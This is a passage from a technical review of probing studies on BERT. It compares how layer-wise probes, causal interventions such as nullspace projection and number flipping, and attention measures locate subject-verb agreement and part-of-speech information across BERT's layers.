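*Derivational Probing* (2025) examines the order in which the parts of a tree become readable, by combining the structural probe with Tenney and colleagues' expected layer. For each layer, the probe takes a learned weighted sum of that layer and all the layers below it. It predicts distances from these mixed vectors, and the minimum spanning tree is computed from the distances as before. Only two groups of links are then scored. Whole-clause links connect the main verb to its direct dependents. In "The concert caused a major stir", they join "caused" to "concert" and "stir". Phrase links are those within the subject, the object or a prepositional phrase, such as the ones from "a" and "major" to "stir". Each group's expected layer is the average layer at which its score improves.

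BERT might build phrases first and then join them, outline the clause first and then fill in the phrases, or do both at once. The study tested the cased versions of BERT-base and BERT-large on 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser.

The share of all links that the probe found levelled off around the middle layers in both models. It stayed level towards the top because the mixed vectors always include the lower layers, whereas it falls when a probe reads one layer at a time. In both models and all four sentence types, whole-clause links had the highest expected layer, and phrase links came earlier. BERT-large's expected layers were only slightly higher than BERT-base's, although it has twice as many layers. In GPT-2, phrases and clauses had almost the same expected layer.

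The result supports the view that BERT encodes phrases in earlier layers than clauses, but the bias towards nearby words could partly explain it. Phrase links tend to be short. For example, "major" is next to "stir", while "caused" is three words away from "stir". If a probe finds short links more easily, phrases would seem to come first even if the layers handled both kinds of link in the same way. Comparing phrase links and clause links of equal length would help to separate the two explanations.

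The study also looked for a connection with subject-verb agreement, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". The researchers scored each sentence by masking one token at a time and combining BERT's probabilities for the original tokens. BERT-base scored the grammatical sentence better in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983.

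They then compared the expected layers for successes and failures. When BERT-base failed, the whole-clause links tended to appear too early. In one successful example, the subject and verb came together around layer 5, after the subject phrase had settled, but in a failed example they came together before that. BERT-large showed the opposite pattern, with the subject and verb coming together around layer 5 in its successful example but only around layer 12 in the failed one. The paper proposes that there is a best time for joining the parts of a clause, and that joining them too early or too late leads to errors.

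The evidence for a best time is weak because it comes from 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models err in opposite directions. In both published failures, the noun between subject and verb is plural like the subject, as in "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". Such a noun is not an attractor and does not favor the singular "avoids", so these errors may have little to do with misidentifying the subject.

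## Subject-verb agreement

Surveys usually place subject-verb agreement at layers 8 and 9 of BERT-base. Those numbers match a study by Jawahar and colleagues, although the surveys credit an earlier one by Yoav Goldberg, which tested only the complete model. The probe in the Jawahar study did far worse than BERT itself whenever an attractor stood between subject and verb. Stronger evidence comes from researchers who altered BERT's vectors and checked whether it then chose the wrong verb form. They found that the subject's vector matters most in the lower half of the network, and the vector at the verb's position matters most from about layer 9.

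### The test on the finished model

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, masked the verb in a sentence and compared BERT's scores for the verb's singular and plural forms. In "the keys to the cabinet have rusted", for example, BERT passes if it scores "have" above "has" at the masked position. The test needs no probe or further training.

Sentences with attractors make the test informative because a model that copies the number of the nearest noun will choose the wrong verb form. In the attractor sentences of Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, every noun between the subject and the verb is an attractor, so a model that follows the majority of the nouns also fails when there are two or more attractors.

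On these Wikipedia sentences, BERT-base uncased chose the right form in 97% of cases with one, two or four attractors and in 96% with three. BERT-large uncased scored 96 to 97%. Goldberg left out sentences with "is" or "are", because a noun after the verb can reveal the answer, as in "the keys are antiques". Including them raised the scores slightly.

The scores were lower on sentences where meaning gives less help. Goldberg also used sentences in which researchers had replaced the content words at random with others of the same part of speech and inflection. BERT-base got 83% of these right, and 81% of the 63 pairs with one attractor. On hand-built sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, it got 85%, the same as people in an earlier study. Some of the 97% on Wikipedia may therefore come from word meanings, or from text that BERT had already processed in training. BERT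 can also use the words after the verb, unlike the older networks in this kind of test.

*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to more languages and other kinds of agreement. It scored BERT on its average predictions over many words instead of on one pair of verb forms. BERT still did well, though its accuracy fell slightly as the distance between the agreeing words and the number of distracting nouns grew.

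### The origin of "layers 8 and 9"

None of these results is for an individual layer, although Rogers and colleagues credit Goldberg in their survey with the result for layers 8 and 9. *Topic Aware Probing* (Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2024) repeats the claim and specifies BERT-base. The arXiv version of Goldberg's paper and the copy Goldberg keeps on a university website have the same tables of masked-word predictions by the finished models, and neither has layer-by-layer results.

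Jawahar and colleagues extended Goldberg's work by testing each layer, and found that layers 8 and 9 performed best. The survey most likely attributed their result to Goldberg. This mistake links Goldberg's high accuracy to a layer-by-layer experiment with much lower scores.

Jawahar and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a masked verb was singular or plural from its vector in BERT-base uncased, using sentences from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Goldberg's results for comparison.

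| Layer | No attractor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 47.1 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 63.1 | 43.7 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| 7 | 95.5 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
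| 10 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 51.5 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| 11 | 94.3 | 66.6 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 42.7 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| Finished model, tested by Goldberg | – | 97 | 97 | 96 | 97 |

Every layer scores between 91 and 96% on sentences without attractors, so the choice of layer hardly matters for them. Layer 8 scores best on sentences with one or two attractors, and layer 9 on those with three or four.

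Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs deeper layers for agreement over longer distances. The comparison of layers 7 and 8 supports this: the two are almost equal without attractors, but layer 8 is 3 to 6 points better with them. The further shift from layer 8 to layer 9 is less certain. Layer 9 leads by 1.5 points on sentences with three attractors and by 3.4 points on those with four, but Goldberg's version of the collection has 946 sentences of the first kind and only 254 of the second, so the standard errors would be about 1.6 and 3.1 points. The average gap between subject and verb also grows from 1.5 words without attractors to 13.3 with four, so the table cannot be used to separate the effect of distance from that of the attractors.

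### Scores far below 50%

The classifier has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. At layer 1, it is right for only 20% of the sentences with four attractors, so it gives the attractors' number for the other 80%. Because this is much worse than guessing, the classifier has apparently detected the number of the wrong nouns.

The way BERT computes layer 1 makes this likely. The vector at the masked position can use only the layer 0 vectors of the other words, which contain each word's identity and position but not its role. The masked position therefore receives a mixture of all the nouns, in which nearby nouns may well count for more. This mixture favors the correct verb form when there is no attractor, and increasingly favors the wrong one as the number of attractors grows. The layer 1 scores follow this pattern, falling from 90.9% to 40.4% and then to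 23.2%.

From layer 1 to layer 8, the probe increasingly predicts the subject's number rather than that of the attractors. With one attractor, it predicts the subject's number in most sentences from layer 4 on. With three or four, it does so in only about 50% of sentences, even at the best layer. The probe is not necessarily guessing in these cases, since it might detect the subject's number in half of the sentences and the attractors' number in the other half.

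### Why a probe can fail where BERT succeeds

BERT's own predictions prove that some of these low scores underestimate what the vectors contain. To predict a masked word, BERT uses only the layer 12 vector at that position. It passes this vector through a small trained network $g$ and compares the result with the embedding $e_w$ of every word $w$ in the vocabulary, so it prefers "have" to "has" when

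$$(e_{\text{have}} - e_{\text{has}})^{T}\, g(h^{(12)}) + b_{\text{have}} - b_{\text{has}} > 0$$

where the $b$ terms are constants for the two words. Nothing else about the sentence enters the calculation. If BERT is right in 97% of sentences with two attractors, the layer 12 vector must determine the right answer in about 97% of them. Yet the probe on the same vector scores 51.1%.

The argument does not extend to the lower layers. At layer 3, for example, the subject's number may still be in the vectors of other words, so a probe can score low at the masked position because the number has not reached it. A low score at layer 12 must come from the probe or its training.

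The most plausible explanation is the probe's training data. In most English sentences, the noun nearest the verb is the subject or has the same number as the subject. A probe trained mainly on such sentences could do very well by relying on whichever noun's number was easiest to read, and its errors would show only on sentences with attractors. Lin and colleagues deliberately created the same ambiguity in their test with auxiliary verbs. If this explanation is right, the table measures how strongly the subject's number stands out against that of other nouns, and the decline after layer 9 does not mean that BERT no longer encodes agreement. Neither Jawahar and colleagues nor Goldberg tested this. Training the probe on equal numbers of sentences with and without attractors would test it directly.

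BERT may also have only a preference between the two forms of each particular verb at the masked position, without a general distinction between singular and plural verbs. Goldberg's test requires only the preference, while the probe needs a distinction that works for all verbs. No one has tested this as an explanation for the gap either, but two other results count against it. BERT also did well in *Does BERT agree?*, where the score was an average over many words. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on masked verbs from the same collection, also with BERT-base uncased. At layer 0 these probes found nothing about number, since every masked verb has the same word embedding. By around layer 7, they removed nearly all the uncertainty about number. Lasri and colleagues did not report results by number of attractors, so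 their probes may have had the same weakness on the hard sentences.

### Number without agreement

Agreement requires BERT to find the subject and match the verb to its number. Many probing tasks test only whether a vector encodes number, which is much easier because the word itself often shows whether it is singular or plural, as "keys" does in any sentence.

The SentEval subject number task lies between the two. A probe on the [CLS] vector has to identify the number of the right noun but does not have to predict the verb, which is visible and sometimes reveals the answer. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, accuracy peaks at layer 6, at 88.1%, while the gain over untrained BERT peaks at layer 9, at 22.9 points. The gain peaks at a higher layer because the untrained model's score drops slowly with depth, from 67.4% at layer 1 to 63.8% at layer 12.

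Neither peak is sharp. Accuracy stays between 87.1% and 88.1% at layers 6 to 10, and the estimated ceiling for the task is 88.0%, so none of these layers could score much higher than the rest. The gain varies by no more than a point from layer 6 to layer 11.

The companion task on the number of the object shows that the gain over untrained BERT can be misleading on its own. The gain is largest at layer 1, at 26.3 points, even though accuracy is lowest there, because untrained BERT happened to score only 50.4% at layer 1, compared with 63.5% at layer 2.

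Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested number together with other inflections, such as tense and the comparative forms of adjectives. They trained probes on the vectors of visible words in 25 language models, including BERT-base and BERT-large. If a word was split into several pieces, they used the vector of the last one. They also calculated selectivity against random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did for ELMo. The table gives their linear-probe results for BERT-base. The random-label column is accuracy minus selectivity.

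| Layer | Inflection (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 97.1 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 |
| 9 | 96.6 | 37.0 | 59.6 |
| 12 | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 |

Of the layers listed, layer 6 has the highest accuracy, but all of them are above 93%. Accuracy in BERT-large follows almost the same curve, with 97.8% halfway up the network. Selectivity keeps rising to the last layer in both models. As with ELMo, much of this rise comes from falling accuracy on the random labels, so the rise is weak evidence that the top layers encode inflection best.

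These results fit the first column of the agreement table. Probes can easily recover grammatical number at every layer if the word carries it or no other noun interferes. Layers differ substantially only when the probe has to separate the subject's number from that of other nouns.

### Attention from the verb to the subject

If the verb's vector gets its number from the subject, one might expect the verb to attend to the subject more than to other nouns. Lin and colleagues measured this with a "confusion score" on BERT-base uncased. For each layer $\ell$ they averaged the attention weights of the 12 heads and calculated how much attention the verb paid to each of two noun phrases, $a_\ell(\text{subject})$ and $a_\ell(\text{other})$. The score is

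$$\mathrm{conf}_\ell = -\log_2 \frac{a_\ell(\text{subject})}{a_\ell(\text{subject}) + a_\ell(\text{other})}$$

A score of 0 means the subject gets all the attention that goes to the two phrases, and a score of 1 means the two phrases share it equally. Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of each of four types. The last column below shows the mean score converted back into a share of attention. This conversion is approximate because the scores are averages of logarithms.

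| Example | Mean score | Share for the subject |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 51% |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 52% |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 | 55% |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 57% |

All four averages are close to an even split, but they differ in small, systematic ways. The other noun draws less attention inside a relative clause than inside a prepositional phrase, as it does in studies of human sentence processing. It also draws less if its number differs from the subject's, whereas attractors that differ in number usually interfere more. The verb "does" appears to have been visible in these sentences, so BERT could use its singular form to identify a singular noun. The experiment therefore measures something different from the choice of a missing verb.

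In a regression that Lin and colleagues fitted, confusion falls by about 0.06 per layer, and the subject's share rises from roughly 40% at the bottom to roughly 65% at the top. The measured confusion rises only at layer 4, where their position probes also become much less accurate. They left the possible connection for later work. If attention in the lower layers finds nouns partly by their position, losing exact positions might temporarily make the subject harder to pick out, but no experiment has checked this guess.

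The score is an average over twelve heads, so one head that attended only to the subject would barely change it. It also does not measure indirect routes. The subject's number could pass to a neighbouring word and from there to the verb, without the verb attending to the subject.

### How to remove or flip a feature

To find out which vectors BERT uses for agreement, researchers change vectors partway through the network, run the remaining layers as normal, and check the predicted verb. The change should affect grammatical number and as little else as possible.

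A linear probe provides one. Its weights form a direction $\theta$, and its answer depends only on how far a vector extends along that direction. The following projection removes that part of the vector:

$$h' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{T}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}}\right)h$$

In two dimensions, suppose $\theta = (3,4)$ and $h = (2,1)$. The part of $h$ along $\theta$ is $\frac{10}{25}(3,4) = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, for which the probe's score is $3(0.8) + 4(-0.6) = 0$, so the score no longer separates singular from plural.

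A new probe may still detect number along another direction, so researchers train a second probe on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can detect number. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

Flipping uses the same directions. Let $b_1, \dots, b_k$ be the directions from the successive probes, each scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_j = b_j^{T}h$ be the extent of the vector along each of them. Then

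$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the number information, as before. Setting $\alpha = 2$ reflects the vector across the boundary between singular and plural. In the example, the vector becomes $(-0.4, -2.2)$, and the probe's score changes from 10 to −10. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the vector further into the opposite class.

If a model uses the feature, removing it should lower the model's accuracy towards chance, which is 50%. Flipping the feature should make the model choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, which is harder to explain as mere damage to the vector.

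Changing a probe's prediction is much easier than changing BERT's. Li and Subramani shifted vectors from one inflection towards another, which changed their probe's prediction in 98 to 100% of cases in most models, but they did not test whether the shift also changed the models' own predictions.

### From the subject to the verb

Lasri and colleagues removed information about grammatical number from one layer and one position at a time, then repeated Goldberg's test on the Wikipedia collection. The table shows how many points BERT's accuracy fell.

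| Layer | Number removed from the subject | Number removed from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the subject's number from its representation greatly reduces agreement accuracy up to layer 6. From layer 9 on, it has no effect, because the information the verb needs has already moved to other positions. At the masked verb, removal has almost no effect up to layer 9 and a large effect from layer 10. Guessing is right at least half the time, so even complete removal could lower accuracy by at most about 47 points. Removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by no more than 1 point at any layer above layer 0, so the losses are unlikely to come from general damage to the representations.

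The results at layers 7 and 8 illustrate the difference between containing information and using it. The masked verb's vector already contains nearly all the information about grammatical number that a linear probe can extract, yet removing it does not impair agreement. Later layers can presumably still restore it from other words.

In another experiment, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over a range of layers. When they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by at most about 10 points, and blocking layers 6 to 10 caused nearly all of that drop. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by up to about 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect. They concluded that the subject's number reaches the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through intermediate words. Blocking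 all attention to the subject hides its meaning as well as its number, so some of the 40-point drop may reflect a more general loss of information. The range also includes layer 5, around which *Derivational Probing* found that subject and verb came together in its successful examples.

BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues found that removing the directions learned by verb probes from the subject had no effect, and neither did removing the directions learned by noun probes from the masked verb. In the first six layers, the two sets of directions are roughly opposite, so a probe trained on verbs gives the wrong answer for nouns. They suggest that this is because of ambiguous words such as "hit", which is singular as a noun but plural as a verb. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs still succeeded on both, which shows that a probe can find a distinction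 other than the one the model uses.

### Reversing BERT's choice

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) flipped the encoding of number instead of removing it. They also used BERT-base uncased, but with artificial sentences that have a relative clause between subject and verb, such as "the author that the teachers admire is happy". They trained the probes on the subjects' vectors and flipped number along eight directions with $\alpha = 5$, either at every position in the sentence or only at the subject.

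In the full set of sentences, the reversal was clearest at layer 8. Without any change, BERT chose the right verb form in 91.7% of cases. Flipping the encoded grammatical number at every position made it choose the wrong form in 84.6% of cases. Flipping it only in the subject's vector reduced accuracy to 57.5%, so by layer 8 the subject's vector is no longer the only place where number is encoded.

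In the lower layers, the effect of flipping the subject's encoded number depends on whether another word also shows that number. In "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows it. For sentences like this, flipping the number at the subject alone in any of layers 0 to 6 reduced accuracy almost to zero. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also agrees with "author". Here, flipping the number at "author" had no effect, and neither did flipping it at both "author" and "admires", apparently because BERT had spread the number over other positions too.

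This qualifies the idea that the middle layers encode agreement. Hao and Linzen conclude that when the subject is the only clue to number, that information stays in the subject's own vector until layer 9, more like a property of the word than of the sentence. The subject's influence fades earlier in Lasri and colleagues' results, perhaps because their natural sentences often contain other clues, such as "these" or "several".

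At layers 10 to 12, directions learned from subjects had no effect, so Hao and Linzen learned new ones from the vectors at the verb's position. Flipping these at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. A linear distinction between singular and plural therefore controls which verb form BERT predicts at layer 12, where Jawahar and colleagues' probe scored between 46 and 63% on sentences with attractors. This makes it less likely that their probe failed because grammatical number was encoded in a form too complicated for it, although the two studies used different sentences.

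Two checks support the result. Hao and Linzen got similar curves from 25 other BERT-base models with different random starting weights, so the pattern does not depend on one training run. Flipping the same eight directions in words other than nouns and verbs did not affect BERT's ability to predict those words, whereas changing eight random directions increased its perplexity 53-fold on average. The main limitation is that the test sentences were artificial. In ordinary text, meaning and context may also influence the verb.

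Both studies help explain why layers 8 and 9 stood out in the probing results. These layers are near the end of the transfer, when the subject's number has reached the verb's position and BERT is about to start relying on it there. BERT depends on the vector at that position even more at layers 10 and 11, although the probe's scores had already dropped by then.

### Finding the right noun

Subject-verb agreement requires grammar to choose which noun's grammatical number to move to the verb, though moving it does not by itself require grammar. In "the skater the officers love is happy", BERT has to treat the masked verb "is" as outside the relative clause "the officers love", or it will make the verb agree with "officers".

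In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) directly altered BERT's information about clause boundaries. They trained probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using only past-tense sentences so that the probes would not learn number agreement by accident. They then changed the masked verb's vector along eight of the directions the probes had learned, making it resemble a word either inside or outside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, the "inside" version should lead to more agreement errors and the "outside" version to fewer.

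Probes found clause boundaries at every layer of the BERT models studied, which had 2 to 24 layers. Changing them affected the verb in the way that grammar predicts only in the middle layers. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on other types, so the model seems to represent being inside a relative clause in a fairly general way. The effects were smaller than those of flipping number. According to Hao and Linzen, the largest was at most 35 percentage points. However, Ravfogel and colleagues changed only the masked verb's vector, and BERT may also encode the clause in the vectors of the surrounding words.

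## Part of speech

Part of speech is the clearest case of two studies that seem to contradict each other. Tenney and colleagues found that it comes earliest of eight tasks in BERT, whereas Liu and colleagues got their best tagging scores from the middle layers. Both results can be true of the same model. A probe can tag about nine words in ten correctly from layer 0, and most of the remaining improvement comes within the next few layers, but the score keeps rising slowly until the middle layers. Tenney and colleagues' expected layer reflects where most of the improvement occurs, while Liu and colleagues' best layer is where it ends.

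### First of eight tasks

Tenney and colleagues tested the uncased versions of BERT-base and BERT-large on eight labelling tasks. In each task, the probe predicts a label for one or two stretches of text. Besides parts of speech, the labels include phrase types, dependency relations, types of named entity, semantic roles (such as who did something and to whom) and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The part-of-speech tags come from OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated English.

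*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) breaks this kind of probe down into steps. The probe mixes the vectors from the available layers, projects the result, pools the vectors for the stretch of text being labelled into one vector of fixed length, and passes that vector to a feed-forward network that outputs the label. For part of speech, the stretch is a single token. The probe has no access to the neighbouring tokens, so it can use information about them only if that token's vector already contains it.

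Part of speech had the lowest expected layer and the lowest centre of gravity, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The tasks came in roughly the same order in BERT-base and BERT-large, and each task appeared at about the same relative depth in both.

The two measures put the tasks in the same order but point to different layers, since the largest mixing weights in BERT-large lie well above the layers that bring most of the improvement. For part of speech, the improvement is especially concentrated in the lower layers, and Niu and colleagues calculated that it shrinks with depth more consistently than for any other task. Tenney and colleagues also report that the largest mixing weights tend to fall on or just after the highest layers that still improve the score, presumably because the hard words are classified correctly by then.

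Part of speech is therefore early compared with the other tasks, but a low layer is not necessarily the best place to read it. *Derivational Probing* makes a similar point about the expected layer, which Tenney and colleagues proposed to describe broadly how abilities progress through the network, not to pinpoint layers.

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual words through BERT-base. They had to search for ambiguous sentences, because 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. One of their examples is "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a television network. The probe first tagged "today" as a common noun. According to their conference poster, the tag changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5.

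In another sentence, "today" was the name of a television programme. By layer 4 the probe had labelled it as the title of a work, but its part-of-speech tag changed only later. The order of the tasks is therefore an average over many words, and individual words can differ from it.

Such words are probably harder for the uncased versions of BERT, which drop the capital letter in "Today" that would suggest a name. Liu and colleagues used the cased versions, which keep it.

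### The best single layer

Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on one layer at a time. When the tokenizer had split a word, they used the vector of its last piece. They tested tagging on two collections, the Penn Treebank and the English Web Treebank. For BERT-base cased, the results were:

| Layer | Penn Treebank (%) | English Web Treebank (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99 | 86.77 |
| 1 | 93.80 | 90.58 |
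| 2 | 95.76 | 93.72 |
| 3 | 96.08 | 94.30 |
| 4 | 96.57 | 94.58 |
| 5 | 96.68 | 94.93 |
| 6 | 96.95 | 95.15 |
| 7 | 96.92 | 95.12 |
| 8 | 96.80 | 95.21 |
| 9 | 96.68 | 94.94 |
| 10 | 96.54 | 94.51 |
| 11 | 96.40 | 94.31 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 93.86 |

The best layer is 6 on the Penn Treebank and 8 on the English Web Treebank, but neither peak is sharp. On the Penn Treebank, layers 4 to 10 score within about 0.4 points of one another, so a different random seed or test set could easily move the peak by a layer or two.

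Accuracy rises much more in the bottom layers. At layer 0, the probe mislabels 10% of the words in the Penn Treebank, slightly more than a probe on GloVe's fixed word vectors. The first two layers remove more than half of these errors, and layers 3 to 6 together remove about another eighth.

BERT-large has a similar rise but a steeper fall. Its accuracy on the Penn Treebank rises from 92.58% at layer 1 to 96.73% at layers 13 and 14, then falls to 92.60% at layer 24. Most of the loss occurs in the last four layers, since accuracy is still 96.10% at layer 20. In BERT-base, accuracy falls by less than a point from the peak to the top layer. There is therefore good reason to avoid the final layer when tagging words with BERT-large, but it matters little with BERT-base.

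Liu and colleagues suggest that the more information a layer encodes for its training task, the less general information it encodes. They tested this on ELMo models, not BERT, and found that the layers best suited to predicting neighbouring words did worse on the probing tasks.

### Early gains and a late peak

Liu and colleagues' scores can support placing part of speech in either the early or the middle layers. The table below uses the best score up to each layer as a stand-in for the score of a probe with access to that layer and all those below it. Each gain is the amount by which a layer raises that best score. The figures are for BERT-large cased on the Penn Treebank.

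| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Best so far (%) | Gain (points) | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.84 | 89.84 | – | – |
| 1 | 92.58 | 92.58 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 94.03 | 94.03 | 1.45 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 94.09 | 94.09 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 95.61 | 95.61 | 1.52 | 6.08 |
| 5 | 95.95 | 95.95 | 0.34 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 96.14 | 96.14 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 96.36 | 96.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
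| 9 | 96.31 | 96.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 96.27 | 96.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 96.26 | 96.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 96.48 | 96.48 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| 13 | 96.73 | 96.73 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 14 to 24 | 96.73 or less | 96.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.89 | 21.03 |

The formula for the expected layer gives $21.03 / 6.89 \approx 3.1$, although the best layer is 13. Excluding the large gain from layer 0 to layer 1 raises the average to only $18.29 / 4.15 \approx 4.4$. The probe reaches 84% of its total improvement by layer 4. The decline above layer 14 does not affect the average, because a probe with access to the lower layers does not need the upper ones.

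This calculation illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't reproduce Tenney and colleagues' experiment, which used other labels, an uncased model and a larger probe. It also ignores any benefit from combining layers. Liu and colleagues' probe on a weighted mix of all the layers scored 97.17%, 0.44 points above the best single layer. If that entire gain came at layer 24, the average would rise to $31.59 / 7.33 \approx 4.3$, still far below 13.

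The same calculation works for other tasks that Liu and colleagues tested on BERT-large:

| Task | Best layer | Average layer of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 13 and 14 | 3.1 |
| Parent phrase, Penn Treebank | 15 | 3.8 |
| Part of speech, English Web Treebank | 15 | 3.9 |
| Chunks | 14 | 4.5 |
| Named entities | 17 | 4.9 |
| Grandparent phrase, Penn Treebank | 16 | 5.7 |

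Among the three Penn Treebank tasks, part of speech comes first in both columns, as it did for Tenney and colleagues. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about the order of the tasks. They differ over how far up the network the tasks sit, which depends on the calculation used. The order is not exact, because changing only the corpus, to the English Web Treebank, puts part-of-speech tagging at the same depth as the parent phrase.

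Later papers often repeat only half of this. *LayerFlow* (2025), which describes a tool for visualising a model's vectors, states that BERT encodes part of speech in layers 2 to 5. Its example is the word "active", whose middle-layer vectors form one group for uses like "active volcano" and another for uses like "the volcano is still active". But "active" is an adjective in both, so the example shows a difference in grammatical function, not part of speech.

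*Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) trained linear probes on layers of BERT-base uncased, with 50 runs on the Penn Treebank, and found results consistent with part of speech being more prevalent in earlier layers. This finding is harder to attribute to the difference between probing single layers and combined layers, since each probe used only one layer. It may only reflect the decline in scores towards the top layers, which also appears in Liu and colleagues' results.

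### Both methods on the same models

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained both kinds of probe on the same models and data, which avoids many of the differences between the two earlier studies. Their models were BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and multilingual BERT, each with 12 layers. For every layer, one probe read that layer alone and another read a weighted mix of that layer and all the layers below it. They used Dutch texts from Wikipedia and the news, with 16 part-of-speech tags.

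When the probes could also use the lower layers, accuracy rose in the early layers and stopped improving in the last ones. The largest mixing weights and the highest tagging accuracy were in layers 5 to 9. As in the English results, most of the improvement came low in the network, but the best layers were in the middle. At some layers, the single-layer probe got worse while the mixed probe got better. De Vries and colleagues infer that these layers add new information but make some of the old information harder to read.

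They then looked at the words behind the averages. All 26 single-layer probes (13 for each model) gave the right tag to 85% of the words in the Wikipedia test set. The remaining 1,720 words accounted for every difference between layers, and the pattern depended on the type of word:

- Probes got better at closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, over roughly the first six layers and then stayed level.
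- They recognised nouns and proper nouns early, and their scores for these stayed fairly stable.
- Verbs kept improving for longer.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

The probes also made different mistakes before and after layer 6. In the lower half they more often confused proper nouns with auxiliary verbs or pronouns, while in the upper half they more often confused nouns with adjectives. Because accuracy peaks at different layers for different word classes, the best layer for part of speech as a whole depends on how many words of each class the test contains.

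The probes on BERTje tagged some words correctly at one layer, wrongly at a later one, and then correctly again. The Dutch word "maar" is a conjunction in "free but responsible", but the probes tagged it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10. They tagged the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may generalise by properties other than part of speech, since "Duitstalig" has something in common with a name.

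These 1,720 words were selected because at least one probe had failed on them, so the scores exaggerate how much layers differ on ordinary text. The results also come from Dutch, and multilingual BERT reached its largest mixing weights at lower layers than BERTje did. The layer numbers should not be assumed to hold for English BERT, but its word classes probably also behave differently from one another.

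Mixing weights also vary considerably between studies. In *What does BERT learn about prosody?* (2023), which used three collections of English speech, the weights for part of speech were mostly in layers 0 to 4. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompting method and found lower centres of gravity for phrases, semantic roles and coreference than for part of speech, which contradicts Tenney and colleagues' order. The paper recommends against drawing conclusions from a single probing method.

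Work on other models gives little support to the idea that part of speech belongs to the bottom layers. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) measured selectivity for six African languages. In five, selectivity was low in the early layers, rose to a plateau in the deeper ones and dropped slightly at the end. As with ELMo, part of that rise may come from falling accuracy on the random tags.

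*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. In the more recent language model it studied, the parts of speech remained distinct at every depth, with a slight dip in the last few layers. The average number of features active for a part of speech rose by only 19% from layer 2 to layer 30, but each category relied on different features at different depths. A property can thus stay readable throughout a network even when the network stores it differently at different depths.

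### Chunks

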